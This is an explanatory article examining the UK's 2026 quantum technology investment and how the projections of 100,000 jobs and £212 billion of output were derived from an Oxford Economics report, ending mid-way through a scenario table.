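# The UK's 2026 quantum technology plan and its projections of 100,000 jobs and £212bn

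## What the government announced in March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the UK government announced that it would invest up to £2 billion in quantum technology: computers, sensors and communication networks that rely on the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light. Up to £1 billion of that is for buying large quantum computers. The government said quantum technology could create over 100,000 jobs in the UK and be worth £212 billion to the economy within two decades. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, gave the Mais lecture, a speech on economic policy, at Bayes Business School in London the same day.

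Neither the 100,000 jobs nor the £212bn appears in the GOV.UK text of *Mais Lecture 2026* (Reeves, 2026). The text has two sentences on quantum computing, in which Reeves made one promise, to buy up to £1 billion of quantum computers from the first UK companies to make them "at commercial scale". The £2 billion isn't in the text either. Officials cut party-political passages before publication and marked each cut, but none of the marks is near the lines on quantum. The £2 billion is in a statement that Reeves sent to Parliament the same day, printed in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), the official parliamentary record. In that statement, Reeves spread the money "over the next decade" and again gave no estimate of jobs or output.

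The projections of 100,000 jobs and £212 billion come from three other documents published that day. They are a government news story released ahead of the lecture, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*; a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026), *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*; and a written statement to Parliament by Liz Kendall (2026), then Technology Secretary. Only Kendall's statement gives the source of the figures, the consultancy Oxford Economics. The lecture is easily confused with these documents. For example, *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* (2026), by the trade body techUK, reported that Reeves had announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum in the speech, but that total is in the news story and not in the published lecture.

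The UK has run a national quantum programme since 2014, and by mid-2025 it had invested over £1.1 billion of public money, according to the government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2025). Three weeks before the lecture, Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords about another £1 billion, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

### What a quantum computer can and cannot do

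An ordinary computer stores everything as bits, each of them either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them, when each gives either 0 or 1. Physicists describe a qubit's combination with two numbers called amplitudes, one for each outcome, and the squared size of an amplitude is the probability of that outcome. Describing two qubits takes four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each additional qubit doubles the count, so describing 100 qubits takes 2 to the power of 100 amplitudes, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

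The government's explanation of why quantum computing is useful is wrong. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that a quantum system "explores thousands of potential answers at once". In *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, published the same day, the number was "dozens". Neither number corresponds to anything in the physics. The department's release mentions a 100-qubit machine that Infleqtion had delivered to the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) in Oxfordshire, and 100 qubits have about 10³⁰ possible readings (1 followed by thirty zeros).

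The explanation would still be wrong with the correct number. A programmer can easily put a set of qubits into a combination of every possible answer, but measuring them returns only one answer at random and loses the rest, which is no better than guessing.

A quantum program needs interference to do better than guessing. Amplitudes can be negative or positive, so when several routes through a calculation lead to the same outcome, their amplitudes may add up or cancel. A useful quantum algorithm orders its steps so that, before measurement, the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel and the amplitude of the right answer grows. Finding such an ordering is hard, and for most problems nobody knows one that brings a large gain.

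Searching a list shows the limits of quantum computing. If a list of a million entries is in no particular order and only one entry is right, a machine that tried every entry at once would find it in a single step. An ordinary computer needs about 500,000 checks on average. The quantum search method that Lov Grover published in 1996 needs about 785, and mathematicians have since proved that no quantum method can do better on a list without structure. The saving grows only with the square root of the list's length, and each step takes far longer on a quantum computer than on an ordinary chip, so in practice much or all of the advantage can disappear.

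Some problems have a structure that interference can exploit, and quantum computers offer much larger gains on these. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors, which is why a big enough quantum computer would threaten encryption now in wide use. Chemistry is the other classic case. The electrons in a molecule obey the same quantum rules as qubits, and the computing power an ordinary computer needs to simulate them exactly climbs steeply with every electron added. This is why ministers talk about drugs, batteries and new materials. No known quantum method would speed up payroll, word processing or most other work that firms do on computers.

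Kendall kept this qualification in the statement to Parliament, writing that quantum technologies will be vastly more powerful "for specific tasks". The size of the gain to the whole economy depends on how many such tasks there are and how much they are worth.

### Why errors need correcting

Heat, stray magnetic fields and small faults in the control signals all disturb qubits, and the errors accumulate as a calculation goes on. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a respectable rate for machines of the mid-2020s, a calculation of a million operations will contain about a thousand errors and its result will be worthless. BCS (2023), the professional institute for IT, noted in its response to the 2023 autumn statement that one of the government's official quantum "missions" is to have UK-based machines capable of a trillion operations by 2035. At the same error rate, a calculation of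 that length would contain about a billion errors.

Error correction deals with this by encoding the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, in many error-prone physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether groups of physical qubits are still consistent with one another. These checks show where something has gone wrong without reading the stored information, which a direct measurement would destroy. An ordinary computer uses any inconsistencies to work out which errors most likely occurred, and the system allows for them. A machine that can do this fast enough to run very long calculations reliably is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer.

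The qubit counts in the March releases can therefore be misleading. Infleqtion's 100 qubits are physical qubits, as are the 256 in the computer that the American company IonQ plans to install at Cambridge University. A single logical qubit can require dozens or hundreds of physical qubits, depending on the design. Steve Brierley, who runs Riverlane, a company that works on error correction, called the technique "the pivotal technology" in a comment that the government published in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*. Brierley has a commercial interest in error correction, but the point is not controversial among physicists.

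### Sensors and networks

Quantum sensors use the same sensitivity that causes problems in quantum computers. An atom that the faintest magnetic field can disturb, for example, makes an excellent detector of magnetic fields. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says researchers at University College London are exploring wearable brain scanners for people with epilepsy. Cerca Magnetics, a Nottingham company that builds such scanners, had more than 20 employees by 2025 and had installed systems in Europe, North America and Australia, according to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. Other sensors find gas leaks or map what lies underground. Quantum clocks and navigation instruments could keep ships, power grids and financial networks running when someone jams the satellite signals they now depend on.

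Quantum networking means sending quantum states from place to place, usually as particles of light. Two parties can use such a link to agree an encryption key and detect an eavesdropper, because measuring a quantum state disturbs it. Engineers hope eventually to use these links to join several quantum computers into one larger machine.

Some of these products are already on sale or in trials, and most do not need a fault-tolerant computer. Computing, sensing and networking share some physics and suppliers, but they have different customers and will reach them at different times.

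### Productivity and gross value added

The £212 billion is gross value added (GVA), the value of what a firm, sector or economy produces minus the goods and services used up in producing it. A bakery that sells £500,000 of bread in a year and spends £200,000 on flour, energy and other supplies has a GVA of £300,000. The total GVA of all producers in a country is close to its gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of the size of an economy. The difference comes from taxes and subsidies on products.

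Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, and Oxford Economics used GVA per worker. If the bakery has six staff, its productivity is £50,000. A 7 per cent improvement would lift that to £53,500 with the same six people, and the bakery might even manage with fewer. Because productivity can rise without employment rising, an economist forecasting both needs an argument for each.

### How the official wordings differ

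Both numbers come from Oxford Economics' *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* (2025), a report commissioned by IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits, two companies that build quantum computers. Oxford Economics summarised the productivity result on its website in *Quantum Computing could boost UK productivity and GDP growth* (2025). Government bodies have since restated the findings at least six times. Besides the documents already mentioned, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, gave a version in *UK leads the world into the quantum age*, and the newly formed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) gave another on 5 December in *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation*.

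| Source and date | Where the gain comes from | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, February 2025 | "quantum computing" | "up to £212 billion" on GDP by 2045 | none given |
| *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, June 2025 | "Quantum computing alone" | £11 billion by 2045 | 126,100 supported |
| Kendall, 17 March 2026 | "quantum computers" | "up to £212 billion" of GVA, from a productivity gain by 2045 | "100,000 new jobs" |
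| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 17 March 2026 | "Quantum" | "£212 billion worth of economic impact"; elsewhere £200 billion by 2045 | "more than 100,000" |
| *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, 17 March 2026 | "the Quantum revolution" | £212 billion "over the next two decades" | "more than 100,000 UK jobs" |
| UKRI, March 2026 | the commitment to roll out quantum computers | £200 billion by 2045 | none given |
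| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 5 December 2026 | "quantum" | "up to £212 billion" | "100,000 highly-skilled new jobs"; further down, "around 100,000" |

The most consequential change is in the second column. Oxford Economics modelled only quantum computing. Kendall's statement and the sector plan both attribute the figures to quantum computing, and the sector plan adds the word "alone". The press releases attribute the same figures to "quantum", in announcements that also promise £125 million for networking and £205 million for sensing and navigation. The £212 billion excludes brain scanners and secure networks, though a reader of the press releases would naturally assume it includes them. This does not make the figure too high for quantum technology as a whole, since sensors and networks might add to it. But the whole estimate depends on quantum computing, the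 branch of the field whose most valuable products do not yet exist.

The government also used "up to" inconsistently. Oxford Economics gives 7 per cent and £212 billion as the most that quantum computing could bring by 2045. Kendall kept "up to" for both figures, but her own department dropped it the same day, writing that "Estimates show" quantum could boost productivity by 7 per cent. That sentence is not false, because it keeps "could", but it makes an upper limit look like a central estimate, and "show" is a strong verb for a projection nineteen years ahead.

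The £212 billion is the extra output in a single year, once productivity has risen, although the phrase "over the next two decades" makes it read like a twenty-year total. The arithmetic suggests an annual figure, because if £212 billion is 7 per cent of the total, the total is about £3 trillion, roughly what the UK produces in one year. The department's release is clearer on this than the news story, since it likens the £212 billion to the annual GDP of Wales and Northern Ireland combined.

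The department wrote that quantum could raise productivity by 7 per cent, "creating more than 100,000 jobs in the process", and that this "would mean" £212 billion. That makes the jobs and the money sound like two results of one event, but Oxford Economics calculated them separately, one for the industry that makes and supports quantum computers and the other for everyone who might use them. Nine months earlier, the government had drawn on the same Oxford Economics report for its *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, which listed 126,100 jobs and £11 billion by 2045, or about £87,000 of output per job. For the same jobs to account for £212 billion, each would have to produce about £1.7 million a year.

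UKRI makes a different error when it describes the commitment to roll out quantum computers as "a move that could add £200 billion to the economy by 2045". Oxford Economics published its estimate thirteen months before the government made this commitment, so the estimate cannot measure what the commitment will add. Oxford Economics did argue, however, that more government support would be crucial if the UK was to benefit.

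By December the ministers behind the March announcement had left office. Reeves left the government in July 2026 and John Healey became Chancellor, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Kendall also left, as Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the technology department with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The merged department still used the jobs projection when it announced the first contracts under ProQure, the programme to fund prototype quantum computers. It wrote that the money would contribute to "the 100,000 highly-skilled new jobs the technology is expected to deliver".

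That is the firmest wording so far, and the hardest to defend. The department replaced "could create" with "is expected to deliver", although further down the same page it returned to "Estimates suggest" and restored the "up to" before £212 billion. It also added "highly-skilled". The Oxford Economics total includes jobs at suppliers and in the shops, cafés and other businesses where quantum workers and suppliers' staff spend their wages, and not all of those jobs are highly skilled. Meanwhile, the plan to buy the machines had become vaguer. In March ministers promised large quantum computers on British soil "by the early 2030s", but in December the department wrote of progress that would "shape plans" for a purchase "beyond 2030".

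## How the £212bn estimate was calculated

Oxford Economics published the report behind the £212 billion estimate on 6 February 2025 and lists three economists among the contributors. Andy Logan, the director quoted in the publicity, had spent 15 years at the Bank of England. Emily Gladstone had been a government economist working on trade and business policy, and Sofia De Martin works on economic impact studies.

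IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits (OQC), a much smaller company that grew out of research at Oxford University, commissioned the work. Both sell access to their quantum computers, so both gain if governments and firms decide the machines are worth paying for. They announced the findings in almost identical press releases, OQC's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025) and IBM's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025), under a headline ending "Government Support is Crucial". Gerald Mullally, then OQC's interim chief executive, called on the government to commit itself "as a strategic investor, customer, and partner". IBM already had a £210 million, five-year partnership with the state-funded Hartree Centre, according to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. In March 2026 ministers met part of Mullally's request by promising to buy quantum computers.

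Companies often pay consultancies for studies of this kind. The commission does not make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to check the assumptions, few of which appear in the public summaries. IBM refers readers to an appendix on pages 60 and 61 of the full report for the method. The press releases mainly give results, in one table for the whole economy and another for nine industries, but readers can work out some of the calculation from those tables.

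### The gains in each industry

For each industry, the press releases give one growth rate with quantum computers and another without them. They also give a "productivity gain" by 2055. All of these figures are based on the assumption that quantum computing becomes commercially viable in 2035.

| Industry | Yearly growth without quantum computers | Yearly growth with them | Productivity gain by 2055 |
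|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical manufacturing | 0.7% | 2.1% | 54% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 3.0% | 4.5% | 54% |
| Oil and gas | 6.6% | 7.9% | 46% |
| Defence | 4.0% | 4.9% | 33% |
| Business services | 2.8% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Transport | 3.1% | 3.8% | 26% |
| Chemical products | 3.8% | 4.6% | 26% |
| Financial services | 4.0% | 4.7% | 24% |
| Agriculture | 2.9% | 3.2% | 10% |

The transport growth rates given here come from IBM's release. OQC's release gives 3.8 and 4.6 per cent, the same as for chemicals in the row below, which looks like a copying error. Both companies also open their releases by saying the pharmaceutical and defence gains will come "by 2050", but their own table gives 2055.

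The 54 per cent gain for pharmaceuticals is the gap between two forecasts for 2055, not growth from today's level. Suppose a group of drug companies produces £100 million a year now. If its output grows by 3.0 per cent a year, it will produce about £243 million a year after 30 years. At 4.5 per cent, it will produce about £375 million, which is 54 per cent more. As a formula, the gain is (1.045 ÷ 1.030)³⁰ − 1, or 0.54. Most of the growth in this example would happen without quantum computers. The same calculation comes within about four percentage points of the published gain for every other industry, and rounding in the growth rates can account for the differences.

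Small changes in the growth rates make a large difference over 30 years, and nobody can forecast an industry's growth precisely enough to rule them out. If drug companies with quantum computers grew by 4.0 per cent a year instead of 4.5, the gain would be 34 per cent instead of 54. Even growth rates that round to 4.5 and 3.0 per cent could produce a gain anywhere from 50 to 59 per cent.

The change would also be more abrupt than the 30-year average suggests. Quantum computers would add very little before 2035, so nearly all of the gain would have to come in the following 20 years. To be 54 per cent ahead by 2055, the drug industry would have to grow by about 5.2 per cent a year from 2035, over two percentage points faster than without quantum computers.

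Some of the growth rates without quantum computers are strange. Oil and gas would grow by 6.6 per cent a year, making the industry almost seven times its present size by 2055. North Sea production has been falling since about 2000. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), economic activity that it cannot assign to any region, much of it offshore oil and gas, fell by 12.0 per cent in 2023. The growth rates may include inflation, or describe the world industry rather than the British one, but neither company explains them. The 46 per cent gain for oil and gas depends only on the gap between the growth rates with and without quantum computers, so a bad baseline would leave it unchanged. But if the forecast makes the oil industry too large, it would give that gain too much weight in the total for the economy.

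Most importantly, the public summaries don't explain why quantum computers would make electrical manufacturers 54 per cent more productive, or which tasks in business services would yield a 32 per cent gain. Oxford Economics may have started with the gains and derived the growth rates from them, or the other way round. It could have based its figures on interviews, earlier studies or its own judgement. Some of these approaches would deserve much more trust than others, but the summaries don't show which it used.

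### From nine industries to the whole economy

Every industry in the table gains at least 10 per cent by 2055, but the whole economy gains only about 8 per cent. The industries missing from the table, such as retail, construction, health and education, must therefore gain less than 8 per cent on average, and some may gain nothing.

An industry's contribution to the total is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its gain. Pharmaceutical manufacturing is less than 1 per cent of UK output, so a 54 per cent gain there would raise national output by about half a percentage point at most. Financial services are a little under a tenth of the economy and would contribute about two points. Business services probably make up more than a tenth, depending on what Oxford Economics counts, and would contribute more than three. On today's shares, most of the 8 per cent would come from banks, insurers,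 consultancies and similar firms. Drug discovery, the example ministers and companies like to give, can account for only a small part of the total.

Oxford Economics' later study, *Economic benefits quantum computing can bring to Sussex and Greater Brighton* (2026), forecasts that quantum technologies could raise productivity in that area by around 8 per cent by 2050. This matches the national figure for 2050, although a local economy has its own mix of industries, so it is unclear how much these shares matter. The mix in Sussex may happen to give the same answer, or Oxford Economics may have applied the national gain to the area. Either way, the Sussex forecast is not independent support for the national one. The study also says that the gain depends on "widespread adoption", a condition the 2025 press releases leave out.

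Adding up the gains in each industry is the simplest way to get a national figure, but not the only one. The government has cited another estimate whose method is easier to follow. The *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* reports an analysis by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which found that emerging technologies could add up to 8.4 per cent to UK GDP by 2035. According to a note in the plan, PwC asked businesses what they intended to invest over the next five years and fed the answers into a computable general equilibrium model, which represents all industries at once. If drug companies become more productive, their prices may fall and workers may move elsewhere, so the effect on the whole economy can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The note says the results are uncertain.

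Oxford Economics advertises its own model, which covers 100 sectors in 77 countries, on the same page as its quantum findings, but does not state there whether it used the model for the quantum report. PwC's 8.4 per cent is for a group of technologies that includes AI, engineering biology and quantum. Oxford Economics expects nearly as large a gain from quantum computing alone, though ten years later.

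The total could also change substantially depending on whether Oxford Economics subtracted what firms would spend on machines, software and specialist staff, and on what it assumed about ordinary computers and AI in the forecast without quantum. If better conventional software would have found the same drug or delivery route by 2045, the gain from that discovery should not be counted as a benefit of quantum computing. The public summaries cover neither point.

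### From productivity to GDP

The last step converts the 7 per cent rise in output per worker into a rise in total output. If the number of workers stays the same, total output also rises by 7 per cent, so the £212 billion does not depend on new jobs.

In OQC's summary, quantum computing companies contributed £135 million directly to UK GDP in 2023 and would contribute between £1.7 billion and £3.8 billion by 2045. The £212 billion gain to firms that use the machines would be at least 55 times as large. Those firms could in principle rent time over the internet on a computer abroad, as many already do with ordinary computing. According to the press releases, the UK needs to support its own quantum companies to get the benefits, but the published productivity tables do not separate the gains from British and foreign machines.

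### Two dates for commercial viability

Oxford Economics ran the calculation for two dates of commercial viability, which is when commercially valuable industry uses of quantum computing are first observed. The £212 billion estimate assumes this happens in 2035.

| Year | Gain if viable in 2035 | Addition to GDP | Gain if viable in 2029 | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1% | £23bn | 5% | £95bn |
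| 2040 | 4% | £98bn | 8% | £200bn |
| 2045 | 7% | £212bn | 8% | £239bn |
| 2050 | 8% | £284bn | 8% | £285bn |

Oxford Economics estimates that quantum computers will make the economy up to 8.3 per cent more productive by 2055. If they become viable in 2035, about half of that gain, or 4 per cent, would arrive by 2040 and more than four-fifths by 2045. This is very quick, since viability means only that somebody has observed a first valuable use in industry. The estimate includes a gain of £23 billion in 2035 itself, and even some gains in 2034, a year before viability.

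The figures for 2029 look like roughly the same curve moved six years earlier. Moving the curve later would greatly reduce the £212 billion estimate. If quantum computing became viable in 2040, the gain in 2045, five years later, would be 4 per cent, which would add about £120 billion to GDP that year. If it became viable in 2045, a delay of ten years, the gain that year would be 1 per cent, or about £30 billion.

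The £212 billion is the more cautious of the two published figures for 2045, but both depend on the technology working and firms adopting it quickly. Oxford Economics started from the assumption that quantum computers will be doing commercially useful work by 2035, which is a question for physicists and engineers. Neither press release gives an estimate for a case in which useful machines arrive later than 2035 or never arrive.

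### A yearly gain and a running total

Every sum in the table, like the £212 billion, is the extra output in one year, not the total over several years. If someone's salary goes up by £1,000 every year for five years, the equivalent figure is the £5,000 more they earn in the fifth year than before the rises began, not the £15,000 extra they receive over the five years.

Oxford Economics did not publish a running total in its summaries, but drawing straight lines between the points in the table gives a rough one. With viability in 2035, the addition to GDP averages about £60 billion a year from 2035 to 2040 and £155 billion a year from 2040 to 2045. That comes to about £1.1 trillion over the ten years, five times the headline figure. Reading the £212 billion as a twenty-year total therefore makes the forecast seem much smaller than it is.

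The running total is also far more sensitive to the date of viability than the figure for a single year. The scenarios with viability in 2029 and 2035 differ by only £27 billion in 2045 and £1 billion in 2050. But over the ten years from 2035 to 2045, viability in 2029 would yield a total of about £1.8 trillion, some £760 billion more than viability in 2035. That difference is more useful than the £212 billion figure to a government deciding how much to pay for an earlier start.

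It would also have to account for the delay before the benefits arrive. The Treasury has long discounted future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year when comparing them with spending today. At that rate, £212 billion in 2045 is worth about £110 billion in 2026. That would still be a very large return on £2 billion, if the spending were the cause.

### The size of the economy behind the figures

Oxford Economics seems to have assumed a fairly small UK economy in 2045, since £212 billion is 7 per cent of about £3.0 trillion. The *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* equates PwC's 8.4 per cent with £223.4 billion, which implies that the economy was worth about £2.7 trillion in 2023. The plan also uses an official growth forecast of 1.6 per cent a year, which would bring the economy to about £3.8 trillion by 2045 in 2023 prices. Seven per cent of that is over £260 billion. Part of the difference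 would disappear if Oxford Economics applied its percentages to GVA, which is about a tenth smaller than GDP. The conversion into pounds therefore does not seem to have inflated the estimate, and if £212 billion is too high, the 7 per cent is more likely to be the cause.

The other years are harder to explain. Dividing the 2029 scenario's figures in the same way gives an economy of £1.9 trillion in 2035, £2.5 trillion in 2040, £3.0 trillion in 2045 and £3.6 trillion in 2050. The economy would be much smaller in 2035 than it was in 2023, and would then almost double in 15 years. Rounding in the percentages can explain only some of this. Even with the most favourable rounding, the economy would be no bigger than £2.1 trillion in 2035 and would have to grow by more than 3 per cent a year until 2050. Real growth in 2024 was 1.1 per cent, according to ONS's *Regional economic activity by gross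 domestic product, UK* (2026).

Growth of more than 3 per cent would be ordinary if the figures included inflation, but the 2035 economy would then be far larger than £1.9 trillion. Oxford Economics may have used a model in which GDP responds to higher productivity only after a delay, which would make the early sums look small. The public summaries do not state which year's prices the £212 billion is in, so they are not enough to settle the question.

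### Comparisons with working weeks, households and nations

To illustrate the forecast, IBM and OQC described a 7 per cent gain as three extra weeks of output from every worker each year, with no extra hours. Oxford Economics equated the same three weeks with an 8 per cent gain. Someone with the legal minimum holiday works about 46 weeks a year, and 7 per cent of that is just over three weeks, so the companies' figure is closer.

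The releases also put the gain at about £7,500 per household. Dividing £212 billion by £7,500 gives 28.3 million households, about the number in the UK in 2023. The companies therefore seem to have divided the extra output projected for 2045 by the number of households in the early 2020s. Few households would receive that amount in any case, because extra GDP goes to company profits and taxes as well as wages.

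The government compared the £212 billion to the combined annual GDP of Wales and Northern Ireland in *UK's "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*. Wales had a GDP of £92.8 billion in 2023, according to the Welsh Government's *Regional gross domestic product and gross value added* (2025). For the comparison to hold, Northern Ireland would have needed a GDP of about £119 billion, or £62,000 for each of its 1.9 million people.

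Northern Ireland is far below that. In 2024, according to the ONS, GDP per head among the UK's nations and regions was highest in London, at £72,201, and lowest in the North East of England, at £29,957. Northern Ireland is much closer to the North East, and its total GDP is around £60 billion. Wales and Northern Ireland together produce roughly £155 billion, more than £50 billion short of the sum in the press release, so the government's comparison makes the forecast look smaller than it is. More recent growth has barely narrowed the gap, since the Welsh economy grew by 0.5 per cent in real terms in 2024 and Northern Ireland's by 0.7 per cent.

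## How the estimate of 100,000 jobs was calculated

The estimate of 100,000 jobs counts jobs in the quantum computing industry, at its suppliers, and at the businesses where both sets of workers would spend their wages. It doesn't depend on the 7 per cent productivity gain. Even if quantum computers did nothing for British banks and drug companies, the industry could still support the same number of jobs by selling to customers abroad.

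Oxford Economics estimated the footprint at 126,100 jobs in 2045, which ministers seem to have rounded down to "more than 100,000". The UK Government's web page *Frontier technologies*, published five weeks after the March announcement, correctly pairs those jobs with £11 billion of GDP instead of £212 billion.

OQC gave the number of jobs only for the most optimistic of three scenarios. The table lists those jobs alongside the industry's own GVA and the GVA of the whole footprint. The footprint figures come from the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* and, for 2055, from the Greater Brighton Economic Board, a partnership of councils and other local bodies.

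| Year | Industry's own GVA | GVA of the whole footprint | Jobs in the whole footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £135m | none given | 5,100 |
| 2034 | £706m | £2.3bn | 26,900 |
| 2045 | £3.8bn | £11bn | 126,100 |
| 2055 | £4.5bn | £12.9bn | 148,100 |

### Growth rates from older technologies

Quantum computing is too new for its past growth to be a useful basis for a 30-year projection, so Oxford Economics used growth rates from three other markets, one for each phase of the industry's development. The patent attorneys Maucher Jenkins described the method in *Is now the time to get your quantum IP in a coherent state?*

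| Period | Phase | Model for growth | Resulting growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2034 | Research and development | The AI market in the US | 16% |
| 2034–2045 | Machines mature and become commercially viable | Mainframe computers, 1960–1971 | 8% to 17% |
| 2045–2055 | Full adoption by industry | Output of high-tech goods in the decade from 2013 | Under 2% |

The yearly rates follow from the GVA figures that OQC published. The dates are inferred from the same figures, which are for 2023, 2034, 2045 and 2055. On those dates, the middle period would last 11 years, the same as the mainframe period.

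Oxford Economics chose AI because it is "a rapidly evolving field which has made large technological breakthroughs". That describes quantum computing too, but the businesses are very different. AI companies sold software that ran on chips their customers could already buy, and earned money from search and advertising long before chatbots, whereas a quantum computing company has to invent the machine first. However, growth of 16 per cent a year is slow compared with recent growth in AI, and it starts from a very small base. Investors and governments could pay for it for a decade even if few customers did.

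Every later figure is a multiple of the base. The CBI, an employers' organisation, counted 574 quantum companies in *What's the value of the quantum economy* and estimated that they support £1.7 billion of GVA a year. Oxford Economics found 5,100 jobs in 2023, which would produce only about £440 million a year if each job produced as much as those forecast for 2034. The two estimates can both be right because the CBI included sensors and networks as well as computers. But many companies work on more than one of these, and a slightly different rule for which companies to include would change the base, and the jobs forecast for 2045 in the same proportion.

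Mainframes, the room-sized computers that large organisations came to rely on in the 1960s, are a better match for quantum computers than AI is. They were also expensive and needed specialist staff, and users often rented time on them. But by 1960 mainframes could already do work that every large organisation had, such as payroll and accounts, which quantum computers would not speed up. Mainframes also succeeded, so a forecaster who uses them as the model has largely assumed that quantum computing will succeed too. Supercomputers may be a closer precedent, because laboratories, weather services and engineering firms buy them for a limited set of hard calculations. The market for them has always been much smaller than the market for ordinary business computers.

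In Oxford Economics' three scenarios, the quantum computing industry grows at 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the rate at which the mainframe industry grew. These percentages seem to be shares of total growth over 11 years, because the quantum computing industry's GVA would rise by about 440 per cent between 2034 and 2045 in the optimistic scenario and 140 per cent in the pessimistic one, close to the three-to-one ratio between 75 and 25. If so, the mainframe industry grew almost sevenfold from 1960 to 1971.

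Applying the shares to yearly growth rates doesn't match the published figures. Growth of 16.5 per cent a year in the optimistic scenario would imply 22 per cent for mainframes. A quarter of that rate would take the quantum industry to only £1.3 billion by 2045 in the pessimistic scenario, for which the published figure is £1.7 billion. If the shares apply to total growth instead, the middle scenario, for which OQC gave no separate figure, comes to about £2.8 billion.

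The optimistic scenario is less extreme than it sounds, because it assumes that the industry keeps growing after 2034 at about the same rate as before. In the other two scenarios, growth slows just as quantum computers become commercially useful, which would be odd. The £706 million for 2034, which is the same in every scenario, is a weaker point. The industry has to grow fivefold to get there, mostly before its machines have been shown to be useful. If it managed only half of that, the optimistic total for 2045 would fall to about 63,000 jobs.

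The last ten-year period hardly affects the government's claim, because the 100,000 jobs are due before it begins. Jobs rise by only 17 per cent in that period, and it is reasonable to expect a mature industry to grow slowly.

### From output to jobs in the industry

Oxford Economics estimated that the average worker in the UK quantum sector produces £128,020 of GVA a year, against £61,900 for the average UK worker. Dividing the industry's projected GVA of £3.8 billion in 2045 by £128,020 gives about 29,700 direct jobs. OQC also reported that only 24 per cent of the jobs would be in the industry itself, and 24 per cent of 126,100 is about 30,000, which matches the first figure apart from rounding.

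According to the UK Government, semiconductor companies employed around 15,000 people in the UK in 2022, and the AI sector employed 64,500 in 2023. To reach the projected size, quantum computing would have to grow from about 1,050 direct jobs in 2023 (assuming the same GVA per worker) to twice the size of the semiconductor workforce and nearly half the size of the AI workforce.

The close agreement between the two methods suggests that Oxford Economics assumed no productivity growth in the industry for about 30 years. The calculations for 2045 and 2055 both work only if quantum workers produce the same £128,020 each as they do now. The assumption is strange, because the same study forecasts that the industry's products will make electrical manufacturers 54 per cent more productive.

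It also inflates the number of jobs. If GVA per worker rose by 1 per cent a year from 2023, about 24,000 people could produce the £3.8 billion in 2045, and the whole footprint would fall from 126,100 jobs to about 101,000. At 1.5 per cent a year, it would fall to about 91,000. Higher productivity would probably raise pay, and the extra spending in shops and restaurants would replace some of the lost jobs. But an industry can produce a lot with few workers. Semiconductor workers produce about £460,000 each, and at that level quantum computing companies would need only about 8,300 people to produce £3.8 billion.

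### How one job becomes 4.2

The other 96,000 jobs in 2045 would be outside the industry. Some would be indirect jobs, at companies that supply lasers, vacuum pumps, refrigerators and legal advice, and at those companies' own suppliers. The rest would be induced jobs, at businesses where workers in the industry and its supply chain spend their wages. OQC did not publish the split between indirect and induced jobs. It gave an employment multiplier of 4.2 for 2055, which means that for every 10 jobs in the industry there would be another 32 elsewhere in the UK.

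Economists usually calculate such multipliers from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall (2026) explain the method in *Demand-side multipliers, policy appraisal, the UK's Government Green Book and transformational projects*. Suppose every company spends 40p on British supplies for each pound it earns. An order worth £1 then leads to another 40p of orders, which lead to 16p, then 6.4p and so on, with money spent on imported equipment excluded at each step. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about £1.67. The real calculation replaces the 0.4 with a table of every industry's purchases, A, and the total becomes (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the table's equivalent of the number 1. To include induced effects, analysts treat households as one more industry, which sells labour and buys goods. They then convert output into jobs.

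The multiplier for jobs is larger than the one for money, which is about 2.9 (the footprint's £11 billion divided by the industry's own £3.8 billion). Workers outside the industry would produce about £75,000 each, much less than quantum workers, so it takes more of them to produce the same output.

Even a multiplier of 2.9 is high, and it is hard to check because the official tables have no separate industry for quantum computing. Oxford Economics must have used a similar industry or collected figures from quantum companies. Figures from young companies could mislead, because a start-up funded by investors can buy a lot of equipment while producing little GVA, which makes its multiplier look large. By 2045 the companies that survive should be profitable, with more GVA for the same purchases. Oxford Economics may have allowed for this to some extent, since its figures for 2023 imply a higher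 multiplier, about 4.8. With 30,000 direct jobs, the multiplier has to be at least 3.3 for the total to reach 100,000.

### Which scenarios reach 100,000

OQC gave no job totals for the middle and pessimistic scenarios, but the same method gives rough estimates. In the table below, only the 126,100 jobs and the GVA figures of £3.8 billion and £1.7 billion are published. The other figures are calculated using £128,020 per worker and a multiplier of 4.2.

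| Scenario for 2045 | Share of mainframe growth | Industry's own GVA | Direct jobs | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 75% | £3.8bn | 30,000 | 126,100 |
| Middle | 50% | about £2.8bn | about 22,000 | about 92,000 |
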